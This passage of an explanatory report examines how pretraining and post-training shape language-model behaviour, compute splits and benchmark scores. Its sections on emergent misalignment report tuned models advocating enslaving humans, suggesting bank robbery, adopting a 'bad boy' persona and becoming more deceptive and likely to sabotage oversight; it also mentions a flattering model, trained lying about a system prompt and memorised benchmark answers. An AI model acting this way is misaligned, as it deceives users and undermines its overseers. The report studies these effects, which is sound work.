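| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AI behaviour added in mid-training only | 67% | 45% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had the largest lasting benefit. Post-training reduced the gap between the model trained on them and the one trained on ordinary text from 36 percentage points to 22. Adding these documents also worked better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because many of them describe an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

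Examples of AI behaving badly had a less predictable effect. When they appeared throughout training, the finished model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but the table supports this only for descriptions that came late in training.

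The effect generalised to a separate set of 1,503 questions that had no matching synthetic documents. On these, the finished model scored 29% with ordinary text and 10% with good examples added. The separate set was needed because the documents covered the same scenarios as the main questions, so the model might have learned the approved answers to those. The effect did not extend to every trait, as post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

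Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The post-training was light by current standards and included no reinforcement learning. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than an AI seeking power, so more targeted post-training might have closed more of the gap. Adding the good documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

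### Flawed code and unrelated misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that tuning a model on a narrow task could change its character broadly. They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and advocated enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two of their controls. Tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did tuning on insecure code presented as educational material.

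The second control is particularly informative because the code still contained the flaws. Someone who gives a teacher insecure code on request is being helpful, while someone who slips it into ordinary work is careless or malicious. The persona selection view predicts that only examples with unrequested flaws will make the Assistant worse in general.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to get money. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

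These results are strong evidence that tuning can greatly change a model's behavior. A few thousand examples in one field changed how a model answered questions about money, politics and personal problems. About 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model tuned on insecure code.

These results are equally good evidence that pretraining matters, because the tuning examples contained no bank robberies or plans to enslave anyone. Reinforcement learning supplied even less detail, since a reward is only a number. The model must have taken the rest of the character from something it had already learned. The misalignment did not depend on safety training, since a version of GPT-4o without it became misaligned to a similar degree after supervised tuning.

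Wang and colleagues looked for the source with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active after the harmful tuning. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the tuned models suppressed them. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text tends to represent any change using features from that text, so it could miss something new that tuning had added. But the steering experiments show that a feature present before the tuning could produce much of the behaviour by itself.

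Pretraining text plays a less direct role than this suggests. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to a set of open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with almost none after tuning on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in one of the models, without any harmful tuning, made 62% of its answers misaligned.

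They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and found many stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Tuning on this human-written text did not reliably make the models misaligned, but tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model had generated from the same material did. The persona selection view offers a plausible explanation, which is that a villainous answer in the Assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. However, the generated pairs also differed from the web text in wording, and Vetter and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered.

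Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, but Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. Tice and colleagues found that including their documents about well-behaved AI in pretraining did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

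### Turning written principles into training

AI companies also write down the character they want their models to have. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that describes the values it wants Claude to have and explains why. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when the company, a developer and a user disagree.

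Developers can use a document like this in training by generating texts that discuss its principles for mid-training, writing example answers that apply those principles, or having a judge model score answers against them, as in constitutional AI. Anthropic says Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training conversations and rank possible answers.

Marks and colleagues see the constitution as an attempt to create a kind of character rarely found in fiction, an AI that is unsure about its own nature and comfortable with being switched off. They think such a character needs to appear in the training text before post-training can elicit it.

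They also warn that training a model to follow a rule can have effects the developer didn't intend. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt confidential. The developer could train the assistant to say that it doesn't know what's in the prompt, or that it can't reveal the contents. Both answers protect the prompt, but the first is a lie, and rewarding it might make the assistant more willing to lie in other situations.

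Giving reasons may help a model apply a principle beyond its training examples. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with a deliberately trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. They trained a small Qwen model on boxed answers to math questions, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set also raised the figure, from 10.3% to 62.5%. They could not explain this result, but evidently something other than the stated reason contributed.

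The larger Qwen model was trained to follow a written philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. The training method, called model-spec midtraining, first trains a model on synthetic documents about the principles and then on answers that apply them. Further harmless tuning weakened the resulting behaviour and could erase the improvement, but the improvement survived better when the model had trained on the documents first than when it had learned only from example answers.

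It is much harder to tell how closely released models follow these documents. Company audits usually test for particular failures. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, tested for only ten, a small part of what a constitution covers. A developer that uses the same document to write the training data, instruct the judge and design the test may also end up measuring how well the model agrees with the judge's interpretation of the principles. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can fall short of its developer's stated aims even after extensive training.

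### How deep refusals go

Post-training shapes refusal more than it shapes most other tendencies. A base model's training data contains many refusals written by people, but the model does not generally decline dangerous requests. Marks and colleagues report that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, appear only in post-trained models, and that these features often relate to refusal.

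Some effects of the training extend beyond the Assistant's replies in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids certain extremely dangerous material even when the text is not formatted as a conversation with the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave it the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, it always changed the subject.

In other ways it is shallow. Much of the choice between refusing and helping depends on the first few words of an answer, because the rest usually stays consistent with them. Further tuning can also weaken refusals. In the models that Vetter and colleagues trained on harmful advice, features linked to refusal, safety guidance and the identity of an assistant all became less active. Since even harmless tuning can erase other trained values, developers need to retest refusals after every later stage of training.

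Safety training gave only limited protection against emergent misalignment. It made little difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became under supervised tuning on bad advice, but the safety-trained version of o3-mini became considerably less misaligned under reinforcement learning than a version trained without safety data. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts.

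The training stage that produces safe behaviour may also differ between developers. De la Fuente and Conmy cite work on Google's Gemini in which many safety-related properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised tuning rather than later reinforcement learning.

### What a system prompt can change

A system prompt can also affect a model's conduct without changing its weights, though the size of the effect varies between models. Tice and colleagues asked their finished models the same questions again after adding the instruction "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant." The misalignment rate barely changed for the model trained on ordinary text, from 35% to 34%, but fell from 13% to 9% for the model trained with good AI examples. The rate for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which they tested for comparison, fell from 44% to 19%.

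Even a neutral description can change a model's behavior. Adding only "You are an AI assistant" raised the rate for the model trained on ordinary text from 35% to 41%, but slightly lowered it for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. This would be expected if the two models associated the word "AI" with different characters.

After a GPT-4o update made the model flattering, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. OpenAI still went back to the old weights, presumably because a prompt could restrain the trained tendency but not remove it. An application that used the flattering weights with its own system prompt would not have benefited from the change to ChatGPT's prompt.

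## Measuring the share of each stage

Itzhak and colleagues could separate the influence of the base model from that of the tuning data because they trained every combination of the two. Dividing a model's ability between pretraining and post-training takes the same kind of comparison, and even then the answer is not a single number. Suppose four models take an invented test:

| | Without post-training | With post-training |
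|---|---|---|
| Weak base model | 5 | 20 |
| Strong base model | 15 | 60 |

The best model scores 55 points more than the worst. If the base model is improved first, that adds 10 points and post-training then adds 45. If post-training comes first, it adds 15 points and the better base model then adds 40. Pretraining therefore contributes 10 or 40 points, and post-training 45 or 15, depending on the order, although the final model is the same.

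The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each stage's contribution over all possible orders, so it favours neither order. It assigns 25 of the 55 points to pretraining and 30 to post-training. This average hides how much of the gain in the table requires both stages. A better base model alone adds 10 points and post-training alone adds 15, while the other 30 appear only when a model has both. The Shapley value splits those 30 points equally between the two stages.

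The size of this joint effect also depends on whether gains are measured in ratios or points. In the example, the better base model triples the score with or without post-training, and post-training quadruples it for either base model. The two contributions are therefore independent when measured in ratios, but more than half of the gain in points comes from their combination.

Developers rarely publish all four models, because they have little reason to put an old, weak base model through their newest post-training. Outsiders therefore usually have to compare a finished model with its own base model. In the table, post-training accounts for 45 of the 60 points by that comparison, which is the highest of the possible estimates.

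### Shares of computing

Compute can be added up across stages, so it is the easiest measure to divide among them. In 2022, InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2% as much compute as its pretraining. According to DeepSeek's technical report, post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million processor-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, or 0.2%. But DeepSeek had distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours do not include the compute used to train that model.

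A year later, DeepSeek's report on V3.2 put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. xAI had already gone further in July 2025, when it described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as "at pretraining scale", though it gave no figures in processor-hours.

According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has since reported using more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. Cursor kept the same base model and increased RL twentyfold. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, concludes that post-training now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories generally. Cursor's case is weak support for that, because a company that builds one specialised product on an existing base model will naturally put most of its own effort into post-training. Post-training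 compute can also easily exceed pretraining compute when the base model is small, and Cursor did not disclose which base model it used.

The best-known figures for the largest developers are SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, which Lambert presents in a slide. In these estimates, pretraining falls from 67% of the two companies' compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The slide, which uses a chart from the news site OfficeChai, labels the later quarters as estimates but does not explain how SemiAnalysis sorted the work into categories.

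SemiAnalysis describes its general approach in its *Tokenomics Model*, a product for investors. The firm counts the chips that each company has or is expected to buy, calculates how many tokens those chips can produce with different models and workloads, and uses adoption and revenue to divide the demand for hardware between training and serving users. If the chart comes from this model, its percentages are inferred from outside the companies. They would show a large change over three years more reliably than the difference between 55% and 45%.

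Anthropic's share-sale filing provides a partial check. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D, not serving customers* calculates from it that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. SemiAnalysis's figures for pretraining and post-training in late 2026 add up to 62%, so the totals are compatible. But Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the 66%, which is the division in dispute.

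Companies may also be doing more pretraining even as its share of spending falls. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending triples each year. Over the eleven quarters that SemiAnalysis's chart covers, threefold annual growth multiplies a budget by about 20, and fourfold growth by about 45. At those rates, 7% of the final budget would be two to five times as much as 67% of the original one, and spending on post-training would have grown between 200 and 500 times.

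### What the computing pays for

Nobody should read SemiAnalysis's figures as meaning that 55% of a model's ability comes from post-training. Most of the compute in RL goes into having the model make attempts, and attempts at practical tasks are long. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's measurements of a million attempts from one day of a production run:

| Type of task | Median duration | Median number of turns |
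|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A group of eight attempts at a typical software task therefore takes more than 12 hours of running time. If all eight fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them, whereas pretraining gets one from every token. Long attempts also use more memory, because the software must store intermediate results for all the text so far.

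Some of the compute goes to models other than the one being trained. Judge models read and score its answers, and other models may watch for dangerous behaviour. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that such monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. Monitoring may be worthwhile, but it makes a model safer to train without making it better at programming.

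The figures may also include research. A developer tries many data mixtures, reward functions and environments before the run that produces the released model. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments also leave processors idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or wait for one another, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. Post-training's share will be larger in an outside estimate that includes failed RL experiments than in one that counts only the final run.

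It is also unclear what to count in a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for customers on their own clouds, and that it is debatable whose compute this is. Including it in OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals would lower the share of every kind of training.

Market pressure and a shortage of good tasks can determine how much compute each stage gets, so the split is not always what the developer would choose with unlimited time. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and put more of its effort into post-training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same treatment because post-training is hard to scale up quickly. It needs high-quality data, which takes time to design and collect, and a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI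 was also losing ground to Anthropic in programming at the time.

A developer may also have good reason to spend heavily on a stage that gives a poor average return. Suppose that for skills either stage can teach, the best plan spends 5% of the budget on RL. A developer might still spend 70% on it if a few valuable skills, such as working through a large software project for hours, can only be learned through RL. Compute shares show how much the developer was willing to spend on the last improvements, which may be small or may be the ones customers want most.

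### Scores after each stage

Test scores come closer to ability, and a few open projects publish them for every stage. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's 2024 recipe, started from Meta's base model Llama 3.1. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version:

| What the test measures | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | After RL with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
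| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Knowledge scores hardly changed. Mathematics and instruction following improved a good deal, mostly during preference tuning, while the safety average fell by almost eight points. Averaging these scores into one would hide that the later stages improved some results and worsened others.

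RL's small gain in this table doesn't show that RL was unimportant. RL came last, so the table credits it only with improvements the other two stages hadn't already made, and the run was short by later standards. If the team had applied RL directly after supervised tuning, some of the gain in mathematics now credited to preference tuning might have been credited to RL.

Each stage's share can change a lot with the training recipe, as Olmo 3 Think shows. Supervised tuning alone raised its MATH score from 43.8% to about 96%, which left the later stages almost nothing to gain on that test. The three extra weeks of RL that produced Olmo 3.1 Think raised the score by about 20 points on IFBench, a harder test of following unfamiliar instructions, by between five and six points on AIME 2025, and by about one point on MMLU.

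Supervised tuning appears to account for nearly all of Olmo's improvement on MATH, but much of the improvement on IFBench seems to come from reinforcement learning. As with other distilled models, part of supervised tuning's contribution probably came from reinforcement learning on the models that wrote the reasoning traces Olmo was trained on.

OpenAI may have unintentionally run a larger version of this comparison. SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of progress in OpenAI's models. That would fit the flat stretch in OpenAI's log-perplexity graph. If the claim is right, the differences between these models show what additional post-training can do for one base model, but not what the same post-training would have done for a weaker one. SemiAnalysis adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google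 gained significantly from larger pretraining runs over the same period, so post-training's share of progress may have been unusually large at OpenAI.

### Converting gains into pretraining compute

A gain of twenty points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of five on another. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model scores 50% after some tuning, and would need ten times as much training compute to score 50% without it, the tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

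"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" surveys techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Where a technique involved tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey goes beyond post-training that changes the weights and also covers prompting, tools and ways of selecting among several answers. Its numbers come from published results, not new experiments.

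This unit has an advantage over points because factors multiply, so it can account for the kind of interaction in the invented example. Its weakness is that the gain varies by task. Tuning that teaches a model to use a calculator may produce an enormous gain in arithmetic and none in translation. Some tasks require a tool or information from after the training cutoff, so no amount of pretraining would help and the gain is infinite. Multiplying the gains of several techniques can also exaggerate their combined effect if the techniques fix the same mistakes.

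These figures predate reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI later suggested that about half of the improvement from reasoning came from RL training itself and half from the extra tokens that reasoning models write. They were unsure of this split because the model they studied, even with its hidden reasoning switched off, wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's.

### Better answers and longer answers

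Toby Ord used the same data to separate the two effects more carefully. He took Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model and assumed its starting point was the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which had already been through ordinary post-training. In the data, each doubling of the reasoning model's answer length adds about the same number of points to its test score.

Suppose the starting model uses 1,000 tokens and scores 40%. If the reasoning model's line passes through 46% at 1,000 tokens and reaches 74% at 30,000, then RL improved the score by 6 points at equal length, and the longer answers added another 28. Ord's actual gains, in percentage points, were:

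| Test | Better answers at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

He accepts that the straight line exaggerates the contrast on the last test, because the starting model's score there is close to zero and the trend must curve. With a curved trend, the part due to longer answers was still substantially larger.

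The distinction matters because a developer pays for training once, but a longer answer costs more every time someone asks a question. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, so a developer could use a hundred times as much RL and only double the total. Once RL costs more than pretraining, as SemiAnalysis estimates, another tenfold increase multiplies the total several times. Ord also estimates that ten times as much RL gives the same improvement as answers three times as long.

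Ord's numbers describe the reasoning model well, but I would not accept "82% from longer answers" as the share of credit. The starting model may not have been able to use 30 times as many tokens productively, and Ord says that RL taught the reasoning model to do so. The missing measurement is the starting model's score with the longer budget. If the extra length would have gained it nothing, RL adds 6 points when counted before the extra length and 34 when counted after it. The Shapley value averages these, giving RL 20 of the 34 points, or 59%. If the starting model would have gained the full 28 points from the extra length, RL's share is only 18%.

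The true value is probably between these two. The s1 model learned to reason at length from 1,000 reasoning traces, with no RL of its own, so the skill of using more tokens can be passed on with little data.

Dan Hendrycks also objected that RL makes models much better at the same output length. Josh You thought that the increase in length would happen only once, with later gains coming from more RL. Ord believes his charts refute both, but they compare one pair of models from a time when RL was a tiny part of training. They can't show what a hundred times as much RL does at a fixed length. Measuring that would require several versions of one base model that differ only in the amount of RL, and the companies that have them keep such results confidential.

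### Filling in the whole table with chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of missing models by using chess, a subject small enough that they could train every combination. Their models write each move as four tokens (the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check) from a vocabulary of only 81.

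The training follows the same stages as a language model's:

1. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters.
2. In supervised tuning, it imitates synthetic reasoning traces. Each trace lists several ways in which the game might continue, written entirely in moves, and ends with the right line of play.
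3. In reinforcement learning, it solves chess puzzles with GRPO. It receives a reward of 1 only if every one of its moves is correct.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and length of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. They found that a simple formula describes the single-attempt success rate R on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

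C is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 operations. L is the model's prediction loss on human games it has not seen, and f(L) is the success rate expected when C equals C_ref. N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. Together they determine g, the number of points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

With invented values for two models of the same size, the formula works like this:

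| RL compute | Short pretraining: f = 40%, g = 8 | Long pretraining: f = 55%, g = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 24% | 31% |
| 10^19 | 32% | 43% |
| 10^20 | 40% | 55% |

Each stage adds more when there is more of the other, as in the example at the start of the section. Longer pretraining adds 7 points when there is little RL and 15 when there is a lot. A hundredfold increase in RL adds 16 points after short pretraining and 24 after long pretraining.

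In the real data, the models' ranking by prediction loss closely matched their ranking by results after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL considered and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would be a perfect match. Loss predicted results less reliably after supervised tuning, before any RL. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and model size added a smaller benefit.

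This is better evidence for Pachocki's measure than OpenAI's own graph, because all the models used the same tokens, test games and later training. It supports his claim about prediction, but it does not show that the base model is the only source of ability, since two models with identical pretraining can differ greatly if one receives a hundred times as much RL.

The formula holds only in the middle of the curve. A model that already solves nearly every easy puzzle has few points left to gain. Shen and colleagues therefore present the relationship as a local trend.

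They also used the formula to find the best way to divide a total compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL on a poor starting model achieves too little. The best share for RL rises as the budget grows. In the actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. When they calculated the optimum across model sizes, it was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is. These shares are for success on a single attempt. For success within 16 attempts, larger models gained little or nothing from RL, and more pretraining was often a better use of the compute.

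The optimal number of tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 formula for the mix of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a given pretraining budget. Commercial developers seem to train on far more data than that. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimates that, because of RL, frontier models may train on 100 times as much data as the rule recommends. Small models trained for longer take less compute to run, both in RL attempts and for customers, and the chess calculation does not include the compute used to serve customers.

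### What RL changed in the chess models

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could measure the probability of each one before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also raised the probability of wrong moves the model already favoured, which helps explain why the model's chance of solving a puzzle within many attempts improved so little.

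They then tested whether RL had simply exaggerated the differences between the model's existing probabilities by raising each one to the same power, as power sampling does. On average, the probabilities did become more concentrated on the most likely options, but the fit was only moderate and the best power varied a lot between positions, so RL's effect was evidently more selective.

The promoted moves are not necessarily new abilities, because a threshold of 5% is generous. A model that gives the right move a 4% probability has about a 93% chance of playing it at least once in 64 attempts, which puts the move well within reach by Li and Liu's standard. But the model would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 16,000 attempts.

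RL also changed how the models searched. They considered more alternatives at each point and became better at choosing the best one they had found, but they did not look much further ahead. They still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

### From chess to language

Shen and colleagues repeated the main test with a language model of 1 billion parameters. They saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, gave each the same supervised tuning on mathematics, and then applied RL on about 25,000 problems. As in the main test, versions with lower prediction loss scored higher after RL, and versions trained on more tokens improved faster.

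That result is encouraging, but the test is much weaker than the one in chess. All 14 versions come from one run of one model size, so the experiment can't separate the effects of tokens and loss, which change together, or test the effect of model size. Seventy per cent of the pretraining text was mathematical, as were the problems. By contrast, a frontier model may train on a hundred times as many tokens, most of them unrelated to software, before its developer asks it to repair code.

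The chess models' best split should not be applied to language models. SemiAnalysis estimates that by the end of 2026, post-training will take about eight times as much compute as pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, or 89% of the two combined. In the chess calculation, RL's best share was below 30%, but it was still rising at the largest budget, 10^21 operations, which is far below the budgets of frontier models. The chess figure also leaves out research runs, and every puzzle in the study was short. Both results suggest that larger budgets favour more RL, but neither shows that 89% is the right amount.

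## How post-training changes benchmark scores and leaderboard ranks

Most estimates of what post-training adds rest on test scores, and a score can rise by more than the model's general quality does. There are three main ways for this to happen:

- The model saw the test items in training. For example, it remembers the exact fix for a bug that a programming test asks it to repair.
- The model practised the test's kind of task. After 100,000 multiple-choice questions, it does better on a multiple-choice exam in almost any subject.
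- The developer tuned the model to what the grader rewards. If voters on a leaderboard like long, cheerful answers, a model that writes them moves up.

Pretraining can cause the first two as easily as post-training can, so an inflated score does not reveal which stage inflated it.

### Test items in the training data

Suppose a model can solve half the problems in a test and has also memorised the answers to a random 10% of the test. Its score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 55%, and the five points it gains from memorisation are often more than the gap between competing models.

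Developers can search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A search for identical text alone misses paraphrased test items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. Information can also leak without any test item entering the data, if a developer repeatedly tries new versions of a model on the same test and keeps the best.

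Outsiders can't search the training data, but they can check whether newer models have improved most on the items that have been public longest. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, did not find that newer models had improved more on tasks released in October 2025 than on tasks released in April 2026. The margin of error was wide, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

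The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after engineers removed faulty problems from an earlier version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

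One reason was that the tests were often wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. If a model that knows only the bug report can't solve those 82 problems, its highest possible score is about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

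The other reason was memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One involved the Django software, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or problem descriptions in detail, and Gemini did so for one problem given only its identifier.

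A model that recalls a fix must have seen it, but that does not show how many points the memory added to its score. OpenAI found that models did better on problems they had seen, but did not estimate the total effect. The projects and their release notes are public, so the models may well have learned the fixes in ordinary pretraining.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones.

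If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the hidden test required, memorized the original code, or submitted an incomplete fix that the test accepted. Tests can be easy to pass. In *OpenGameEval*, a program that did nothing passed four of the 84 core tasks. Real models failed three of those four in 9% to 22% of attempts because they broke something that already worked.

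### Practice on the test's kind of task

A model can prepare for a test without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this mattered for 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They described each model's accuracy A with the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

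C is pretraining compute, r is the score from random guessing, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and α is the gain from additional compute. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 worked math problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

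The newer models' original lead more likely came from getting better at multiple choice than from memorising questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no apparent advantage in the usual format, which doesn't require choosing a lettered option. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models pulled ahead. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

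A base model's benchmark score can already reflect a good deal of preparation for the test before any post-training. Some developers have put instructions and answers into their pretraining data, and others have chosen their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a procedure for choosing data this way, which scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and then trains a classifier to pick similar documents from the whole collection.

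The equal-practice method also has a weakness, because working through 600,000 math problems teaches mathematics as well as the test format. After that much training, two models can score the same even if one was better at mathematics beforehand.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, testing each model with and without tuning on the benchmark's own training questions. Without this tuning, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average. With it, they did so about 88% of the time. (The paper reports these as rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76.) A base model's perplexity before the tuning also predicted its score afterwards, as prediction loss did in the chess experiments. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the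 tests were multiple choice.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to reasoning models. Their practice has two steps and needs only one solved problem:

1. Reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer shows the model what the task looks like.
2. The model answers the test questions 32 times each, and training rewards the answers that agree with its own most common one. The correct answers play no part.

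According to the papers that introduced them, various tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After every model had this practice, the lead almost disappeared. The result was similar for a small Llama model on MATH-500:

| Model | Score in the original paper | Score after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model with extra math training | 0.6% | 40.5% |
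| The same model after RL | 50.0% | 46.3% |

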